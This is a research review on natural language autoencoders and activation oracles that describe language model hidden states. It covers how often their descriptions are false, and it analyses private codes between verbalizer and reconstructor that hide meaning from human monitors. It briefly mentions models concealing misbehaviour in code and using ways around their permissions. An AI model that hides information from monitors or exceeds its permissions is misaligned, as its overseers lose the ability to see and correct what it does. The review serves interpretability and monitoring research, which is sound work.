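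This is the paper's strongest evidence that verbalizers report their own knowledge as though it were the subject model's. The mismatch in knowledge was artificial, since researchers rarely use a verbalizer that knows more than the model it describes. But a verbalizer that is a copy of the subject model could also answer from its own knowledge constantly, and its answers would usually be right.

The question's wording can also influence the answer. In one example, the hidden states came from the text about the New Zealand coin, but the question included the claim that the currency "must be" the shekel, and the LatentQA verbalizer answered that it was. When the question only tentatively suggested the forint, the verbalizer corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

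### Oracles and invented biographies

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism in their paper on activation oracles. They built their own version of the shuffled dataset, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, and trained copies of several models on it. The oracles had been trained only on hidden states from the original models. As before, the source prompt contained only a name.

For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without verbalizer training to about 14% with the full training set. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore seem to have read some facts that were neither in the text nor in their own weights, which the LatentQA verbalizer had failed to do.

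Random guesses would seldom be right, because a given answer often applied to only three to five of the 100 people. But guessing could still explain some of the oracle's 14%, since some answers are probably more common than others, and a trained oracle may be better than an untrained model at giving a short, popular answer. Feeding the oracle hidden states from the original model, which never learned the biographies, would show how much. A similar comparison in Li and colleagues' data reproduced nearly the whole score. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for Claude's 35%.

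It is also unclear what a good score would be. Karvonen and colleagues note that the probe in Li and colleagues' experiment reached only 25%, although on a different dataset. They also found that the subject models' knowledge was fragile. The models answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would score 50%.

On those yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the subject models themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may have access to information that the subject model struggles to use. Alternatively, training on biographies may have made the subject models worse at answering yes-or-no questions. Either way, the oracles' own training didn't include these people, so they must have got the information from elsewhere.

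### Descriptions that beat the text

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a case where answers based on descriptions of hidden states were better than answers based on the source text. The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer trained together with a second model that rebuilds the hidden state from the description. Both the verbalizer and the subject model were versions of Qwen3-8B.

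Bazzani and Mossing looked for properties that help a model predict the next word but that a chatbot doesn't normally learn to report. They chose when a book was written, the native language of someone writing in English, and a blogger's age. The test material included 996 book excerpts from 1700 to 1920 and 849 essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

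Qwen3-8B then answered each question twice, once after reading the text and once after reading only descriptions of the hidden states at four to eight random places in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every one of the 32 question wordings tested.

This information was privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, at least with respect to Qwen, because asking Qwen about the text didn't reveal it. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, so an investigator with access to Opus would have had little use for the verbalizer here.

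The gain may not come entirely from the hidden states, either. The verbalizer first learned to imitate descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written after reading texts, so it may have learned from Sonnet which features to notice. The scores improved further in a later stage that rewarded only accurate reconstruction, which suggests that imitating Sonnet doesn't explain all of the gain. Writing many short descriptions of a text might also help a small model even if it started from the words instead of the hidden states.

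A fairer baseline would be a second copy of Qwen with the same training that reads the text instead of the hidden states. Bauer and colleagues tried something similar with an oracle, in a single run, and the version that read text did about as well. If the NLA beat this baseline, that would be much better evidence that hidden states contain something Qwen can't get from the words.

### Predicting what an edit would change

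Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark. If it then answered correctly, the mark had misled it, but if it repeated the wrong answer, it had made the mistake by itself.

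Claude Opus 4.8 then had to tell apart 438 cases of each kind using a description of the hidden state at the last mark. Its score improved early in the NLA's training and then leveled off, and changes to the training method that helped on most other tests didn't help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

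They drew partly on *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which had tested such questions on a much larger scale. The underlying idea, that a good explanation should help people predict what a model will do in related cases, comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

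Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 search models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, for odd behavior and then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

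The researchers used these experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into features with short labels.

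None of the tools helped. The AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma was:

| Predictor | Text only | Oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the subject model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

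The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but they almost never connected the two. Only 3 of the 479 true claims examined had a description stating that one caused the other. Indirect clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the conversation given to the predictor already contained nearly all of the information in these clues, and adding them changed the AUC by only 0.001.

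Sometimes the NLA's descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up information on the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for a different tool, the only place it appeared. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. When the researchers changed it, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc".

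The connection with famous streamers may have come from the verbalizer's memory, or it may have been present in Gemma's hidden state without influencing the choice. In the second case, the description would have matched the hidden state but still been wrong as an explanation of the choice. The lack of improvement therefore shows that the descriptions gave a capable reader trying to work out causes nothing useful beyond the conversation itself, but it doesn't show that they were false.

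The strength of the reader may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions helped Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer questions about the text. The predictors in the larger study were far more capable than the models they studied, and they answered questions about causes. Testing Qwen3-8B as the predictor in the larger study would show which difference matters more. This matters for the most advanced models, because there may be no stronger model to read their conversations.

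In a blog post of the same title, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss how far the result applies to real investigations. In Anthropic's safety reports, verbalizers are mostly used to find out what a model believed, such as whether it knew that its code was concealing misbehavior. The behaviors in the experiment were simpler, and more sophisticated ones may be easier to recognize in hidden states. But claims about what a model believed often imply that the belief affected its behavior. For example, learning that a model considered a way around its permissions legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have used it without that belief. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence. They also note that most of the published case studies don't compare the verbalizer's answers with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone.

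Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether a model could guess the causes of strange behaviors without an NLA, using four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the cause with one. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without mentioning the cause and asked for five possible explanations. For every combination of case and model, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In these cases, an NLA wasn't needed to come up with the right explanation, though it could still help decide between guesses.

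The researchers also looked for privileged information without a verbalizer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. If a model could draw on its own hidden states, it should predict its own behavior better than the other model does after training on the same examples, but neither did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) had found such an advantage with the same two models, but only for the effect of a hint in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that a model needs more training to use its privileged information on more varied questions.

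## Must a description be true if the hidden state can be rebuilt from it?

Researchers can train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) without knowing what any hidden state contains, because training rewards the model that describes a hidden state (the verbalizer) when a second model can rebuild the state from that description. But a false description can still lead to a good rebuild. One NLA rebuilds hidden states about as well as a normal one, although nearly all of its claims about the text are false.

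### Two models and a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. The verbalizer and the second model, called the reconstructor, both start as copies of the subject model. One round of the process has four steps:

1. The researchers take the hidden state of one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the subject model, and rescale it to a length of 1.
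2. They multiply it by a constant and insert it in place of a placeholder in a fixed reading prompt, before the first layer. The verbalizer then writes a description made up of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads the description inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that the hidden state came from. A learned transformation, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, turns its own hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original.
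4. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between the original h and the estimate ĥ:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Plain copies of the subject model did badly at this. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer hidden state in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. So the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and summarized the features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer was trained to produce each summary from the hidden state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude never saw the hidden states, so its summaries are guesses about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

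The main stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and those that allow a closer reconstruction get higher rewards. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to estimate the hidden state more accurately from these descriptions. A penalty for moving the verbalizer's word probabilities far from their values after the warm start helps keep the descriptions in readable English.

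Chalnev had published an independent version, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, in March 2026. It works on hidden states from the middle of Qwen3-8B. Its warm start trains on LatentQA's questions and on predicting nearby text, instead of on summaries.

### Variance explained

The usual score for a rebuild is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

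where h̄ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that ignores the description and always returns the average scores 0.

Suppose there are only two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.1) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, its squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70.

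Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took longer. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

FVE compares the rebuilt vector with the original and doesn't measure whether the description's claims are true, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true. Among Anthropic's three main NLAs, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they conveyed known facts. The three subject models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

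### Why a good rebuild might seem to be enough

The reconstructor receives neither the source prompt nor the hidden state, so if its estimates are better than the average vector, the description must have carried information about the hidden state. If the description of the Dallas sentence mentioned Oklahoma instead of Texas, the reconstructor would presumably build a vector for Oklahoma and score worse. The reconstructor also starts as a copy of a model that understands English, so one would expect it to read the description much as a person does.

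NLAs also avoid a weakness of activation oracles. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA gets no such cue, so they give more weight to a description that mentions Russian unprompted.

A good rebuild requires an informative description. It would also require a true one only if the reconstructor took the words in their ordinary sense and every false claim made the rebuild worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their training objective guarantees neither readable text nor any connection in meaning between the text and the hidden state. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observes that the rebuild score is still the main criterion NLA users apply.

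### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could settle on a code that only they understand. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï proves that no rebuild score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "green" and "purple" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every rebuild stays exactly the same, but a human reader now learns that the purple broccoli is green. In symbols, if V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible rewriting of texts, then

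(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The two rewritings cancel, so any score that depends only on the round trip is blind to them. The proof doesn't make such codes likely. An NLA that starts from plain English has no particular reason to swap its color words, and Denamganaï notes that good rebuilds and readable descriptions may still go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

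Codes can arise, though. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They therefore tested their finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims and cutting the description to two or three sentences each lowered the FVE more, but these rewrites also delete information, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

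These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or word order, but they would miss a code carried by the content. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, Chalnev's verbalizer described a Sarah giving away marbles. This was probably just a loss of detail. But if Sarah and her marbles had reliably stood for Alice and her apples, translating the description into French would have preserved the code.

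Dingeto found codes of this kind in an artificial setting. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling the gaps in a template, so the true content of every hidden state was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to see whether the rebuild depended on it. In all five runs with standard training, the pair came to rely on claims that were false. One code used a claim about a gap whose content the subject model had not yet read, so the claim couldn't have described anything in the hidden state.

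Testing with a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer revealed the codes. For the affected gaps, the share of claims that mattered to the rebuild fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims would have lost their effect too.

For full-sized NLAs, the evidence from such swaps is milder. *On the Monitorability* reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written for another model, but loses the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the information is therefore in a form that another model's reconstructor can use, but some of the improvement from training may depend on the particular pair of describer and reconstructor.

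### Copying the text

A verbalizer could also score well by reproducing the source prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model's earlier layers, so given the same text, it will compute close to the same hidden state. For the Dallas sentence, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" would score well even though it doesn't mention Texas, because the reconstructor would infer Texas in its own layers. Chalnev writes that training rewards the verbalizer for text that "makes the model land in a similar state".

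Anthropic's NLAs cannot copy a source text in full, because their descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts in training are longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see descriptions that quote sentences from the text. Anurin concluded that the NLAs released for open models largely summarize their input.

Chalnev's arithmetic test shows that a summary of the context can leave out information in the hidden state. The subject model read expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", and the verbalizer described the hidden state at the final space. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe recovered the first digit every time. The description contained that digit in only 26 of 50 cases and never gave the full answer. The verbalizer mostly named numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the problem was. Yet when the same NLA described 1,000 hidden states, the rebuilt vector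 was closest to the right original in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip works, but not that the descriptions are good.

More training can make the problem worse. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs and found that scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, scores on two of the tests fell while the rebuilds kept improving. One was the test of when a book was written. The other checked whether the description of a hidden state just before the answer to a math problem mentioned a plausible method of solving it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training goes on, information that helps the rebuild may displace information that would help an investigator.

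### Picking out a state without explaining it

A description can pass the reconstruction test without being true, even if it is in ordinary English and copies nothing. Šekrst and Geld give an example in which one part of the description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The list identifies the state and may be all that the reconstructor needs. If the claim about what the state does adds nothing to the reconstruction, replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would leave the score unchanged.

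An explanation can affect the rebuilt hidden state, but it gets credit for moving the estimate closer to the original vector whether or not it is correct. A false claim that moves the estimate closer therefore gets the same credit as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt hidden state became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results are expected if the score rewards closeness to the right topic, since true claims tend to be closest.

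The results fit that reading, but they also fit a less pessimistic one in which the reconstructor responds to truth, though imperfectly. Either way, the test covered only claims about the text, such as which dynasty it mentions. It included no claims about what the model was doing with the text, which matter most to people who use NLAs to look for hidden motives.

Dingeto's audit of the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that specific claims hardly affect the score. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and the rebuild became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. But the rebuilds also stayed accurate when the descriptions were paraphrased and became much worse when the content words were masked, as one would expect if the score depends mostly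 on the description's general subject. A probe found specific facts in the hidden states much less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details in the descriptions may have had no basis in the hidden state.

### Starting from false descriptions

Claude's summaries are the only part of the standard training that rewards statements for fitting the text. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed these summaries to test how much the finished NLA depends on them.

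The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer added it to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since words that don't help the rebuild take up space that other words could use.

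Then they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many claims in the NLA's own descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

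The NLA trained on false summaries eventually rebuilt the hidden state almost as well as the normal NLA, but its claims were still about ten times less likely to be plausible. Training removed the Carthage sentence because it didn't help rebuild the hidden state, but there was no comparable pressure to remove false claims that did help. Even the normal NLA's claims became less plausible during reinforcement learning.

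Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The descriptions may contain just enough truth for the rebuild, because Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when it was supposed to make everything up. The last paragraph of a description, which covers that word, matters far more to the rebuild than the others. An NLA trained on only the last paragraphs of normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may relate to the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. That would be a private code in the content, like the ones in Dingeto's templates.

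One test would be to give the false descriptions to a reconstructor trained on normal summaries. The reconstructions should stay fairly good if they depend mostly on the correct last word, but get much worse if they depend on the original reconstructor having learned to decode falsehoods.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes plausible claims much more often, although its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of either NLA in this experiment. So NLAs for larger models may produce better descriptions, but FVE doesn't show this.

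### True accounts and near misses

People who monitor a model with an NLA usually want to know which of several accounts of the model is true, rather than to rebuild a vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* analyzes this difference using ideas from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop a shared language by solving tasks together. In its terms, an NLA trains on a game in which the listener must rebuild what the speaker saw, while monitoring is a game in which the listener must pick the true account from a set that includes false ones. The training game doesn't require the verbalizer to rule anything out, so a description like "a legal question about a brand" may lead to an accurate reconstruction without helping anyone decide whether the conversation was about trademark or copyright.

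Denamganaï therefore expected NLA descriptions to identify the conversation they came from but not to separate its true account from near misses. Testing this required two assumptions, since nobody can observe what is true of a hidden state:

- A short account that a language model writes from the conversation is true of the subject model's processing. A second check against the conversation removed 66 of 400 accounts.
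- An edited version of that account is false if the content it adds appears nowhere in the conversation.

In each test, a reader ranked one true account against up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. The reader's score was the share of false versions it ranked below the true account. Denamganaï compared this with the reader's score on the same accounts when the evidence came from a different conversation. For example, a language model that read the NLA's descriptions scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with one from a different conversation. This difference is 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score of 1.

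For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were:

| Reader and evidence | Original wording | True account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, NLA description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor, hidden state | 17.7% | 2.4% |

The analysis made five predictions, and most of them held:

- Readers can tell which conversation a description came from. All but one weak reader could, and for Qwen the others closed at least 58% of the gap.
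- The reconstructor can't tell the true account from near misses. Its small advantage came from the wording and nearly vanished after rewording.
- A reader with the full conversation can tell them apart, as the first row of the table confirms.
- Every reader's gain survives a rewording of the true account. This failed for the reconstructor but held for the language model.
- The NLA's own reconstructor gets more from the descriptions than a reconstructor from another NLA, because the pair shares a private code. For Qwen, it did no better. For Gemma-3-12B, it led by 12.2 points with the original wording and fell behind after rewording.

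Private codes therefore don't explain the poor results, which were similar for both NLAs. The language model scored somewhat higher with Gemma's descriptions, at 25% to 26%, but still far below its score when given the conversation.

The descriptions may still have been faithful despite these results. Each description covered a single hidden state near the end of a conversation, and that state may not have contained the detail that separated the accounts. If it didn't, leaving the detail out doesn't make the description unfaithful. A linear probe on the same hidden states closed only 17.3% of the gap, and 4.9% after rewording.

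This excuse is less convincing for a second experiment, in which Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï asked the questions again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answers. On general-knowledge questions, a probe of the hidden state just before the answer could distinguish answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't, with an AUC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic. Such a description could be entirely true, and the hidden state could be rebuilt well from it, even if it contained nothing about why the model gave its answer.

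### Evidence that the descriptions follow the hidden states

In addition to using the rebuild score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the labeled features from sparse autoencoders. They found strong agreement, though it was hard to measure precisely because the descriptions are often more specific than the labels. For example, if a description names a Korean king, the label "Korean history" supports its general theme but not the name.

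They also tested the descriptions at several points in training, on tasks where they could anticipate what a hidden state would encode. Scores on all five tasks rose along with the FVE for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on classification questions for Opus 4.6. A model with access to the full text would probably do well on all of the tasks, so the scores don't show that the descriptions add anything to the text. But training rewarded only how well the hidden state could be rebuilt, so the rising scores are evidence that descriptions tend to become more informative as the rebuilds improve, at least for a while.

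This is compatible with Zhang and Turner's finding that claims became less plausible. A description can gain both one useful fact and several false details. The fact would affect results on the five tasks, while a count of plausible claims would mostly reflect the false details.

Some of the best evidence for the verbalizer comes from vectors it wasn't trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether descriptions reflect arithmetic on hidden states. For example, if directions in the hidden states correspond to meanings, subtracting the hidden state for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give a result close to "queen". The researchers built about 30,000 such combinations for each of four models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, and gave them to the published NLAs.

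When the hidden states came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. The verbalizer might have produced "queen" just from detecting "king" and "woman", so the researchers checked the descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words, and 91% to 95% of these named the expected word. In analogies where the hidden state for "woman", or its equivalent, never led to the expected word by itself, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still named it.

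A verbalizer that only produced likely text about a general topic could hardly have done this. The descriptions depended on the vector's direction closely enough to distinguish adding a word from subtracting it. Still, naming "queen" identifies a vector, which Šekrst and Geld agree NLAs do well. The test doesn't cover claims about what a model is doing with a concept or why.

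## How often do the descriptions state false things, and what reduces it?

In most natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that researchers have checked, most claims about the source text are false or unsupported by it. The share of such claims depends on the subject model and on how specific the claims are. Several teams have tried to lower it by changing the training reward, rebuilding the source text before answering questions, or changing the subject model.

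### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims, sorted them by specificity into themes, named entities and details, and checked them against the text. For a text about Korean historical records, a claim about the theme would be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about a named entity mentions a historical figure called Jungjong, and claims about details include alleged quotations. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

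Some gap of this kind is inevitable, because a vague claim is easier to get right. But the false claims were usually related to the text's subject. In one case the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the dynasty, although the text didn't mention the chronicle.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also described the hidden states of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final description appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens.

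Trusting repeated claims more makes sense when the errors are random inventions, which are unlikely to come up twice. It wouldn't catch an error with a constant cause, such as reporting green at every token because the verbalizer associates broccoli with green. Themes probably also recur more often than details, so selecting repeated claims may partly mean selecting vaguer ones.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims tend to matter more to the reconstruction than false ones.

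### Useful but unsupported

A description can be informative and mostly wrong at the same time. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the two separately. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges that received different material:

- The utility judge gets a description and a question, but not the source text. It has to classify the text (by topic, sentiment or tense, for example), pick the true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the subject model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
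- The source-support judge gets both the description and the text. It splits the description into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge gets only the description and counts defects such as unclear wording, inconsistency and repetition.

The source-support judge's labels give the assertion risk:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

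Suppose the source prompt is "Here is a purple broccoli" and a description contains four claims: the text mentions a vegetable, the vegetable is broccoli, the broccoli is green, and the sentence comes from a cookbook. The first two claims are supported, the third is contradicted and the fourth is unsupported, so the assertion risk is 50%.

For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the results were:

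| Subject model | Classification accuracy | Right continuation chosen | Assertion risk | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A reader with only the description could classify the text correctly at least 79% of the time, even though more than three quarters of the claims were unsupported. The figure for Qwen is close to that of Zhang and Turner, who judged 7.6% of the claims from their own NLA for the same model to be plausible.

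These tasks mostly ask about general properties of a text, which the descriptions convey best. Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test with 658 pairs of similar texts, each with a question that the two texts answer differently. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" Without a description, the judge could only guess. With the right description, it typically gave the correct answer a probability of 60% to 67% after the warm start and 68% to 82% late in training (converted from the reported averages). The descriptions convey some specifics, but far less reliably than they convey the topic.

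Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs with the standard recipe for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They combined assertion risk and writing defects into one index. Over the course of training, the correlation between this index and FVE, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

High correlations are expected here because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. Also, half of the index consists of writing defects, which increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, while assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points. Together with Anthropic's flat rate and the falling plausibility that Zhang and Turner found, the results show that standard training doesn't reduce false claims and often adds to them, but they don't show that better rebuilds require more falsehoods.

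### How a false name can be informative

One of Lek and colleagues' examples helps explain why training allows false claims. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA for Qwen gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell".

All three names are wrong and contradict one another. But a reader can still learn that the text is revealing someone's real name, that the person is probably a man, and that the text has just reached the end of a surname. The invented surnames also resemble the real one, since "Ellzell" and "Grizzell" share their last four letters.

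The reconstructor can use the same clues. A vector for a surname ending in "-zell" is probably closer to the original hidden state than a vector for no name, so training rewards the false name.

### False of the text or of the hidden state?

All of these rates come from comparing descriptions with the source text. As in the broccoli example, a claim can be false about the text but true about the hidden state, or the reverse.

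Like Anthropic's analysis, Lek and colleagues' rates leave out claims about what the model was computing. They also leave out predictions about later text. The verbalizer invents surnames, so trusting its claims about the computation would be reckless, but nobody knows whether those claims are wrong more or less often than the ones researchers can check.

Dingeto provides some evidence about what the hidden states contained when the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B made false claims. For 316 of these claims, the correct detail was a single token, so Dingeto could look for it in the hidden state. The logit lens ranked it among the 50 most likely tokens in 0.6% of cases, and a trained probe did so in 4.7%. Even in the last layers, the logit lens did so in only 10.1% of cases.

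The correct detail was probably absent from most of these hidden states, although both tools can miss information. The verbalizer therefore seems to have made up missing details more often than it misread encoded ones. When a hidden state lacks the detail, a faithful description would leave it out, and a description that included it would be correct only by chance.

This may be why choosing among several descriptions doesn't help much. Dingeto had the verbalizer write five descriptions and let a judge pick the most truthful. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because truthful descriptions were rare among the candidates.

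### Rewarding what squared error ignores

Lek and colleagues developed a different reward for training NLAs. They start from a limit of the usual one, which depends on the squared distance between the hidden state h and the reconstructor's estimate u. Since both vectors have length 1,

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u

where h·u is the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Usually, several hidden states fit the same description. Let μ be their average. The best estimate points in the direction of μ, and the lowest expected loss is

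2 − 2‖μ‖

So the description affects the best possible loss only through the length of this average. Any information that leaves the average unchanged earns nothing.

In Lek and colleagues' example, a hidden state has two numbers and points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel out, so the average is still zero. The description "right or up", added here for comparison, also rules out half of them and earns a large reward:

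| Description | Hidden states that fit | Average | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
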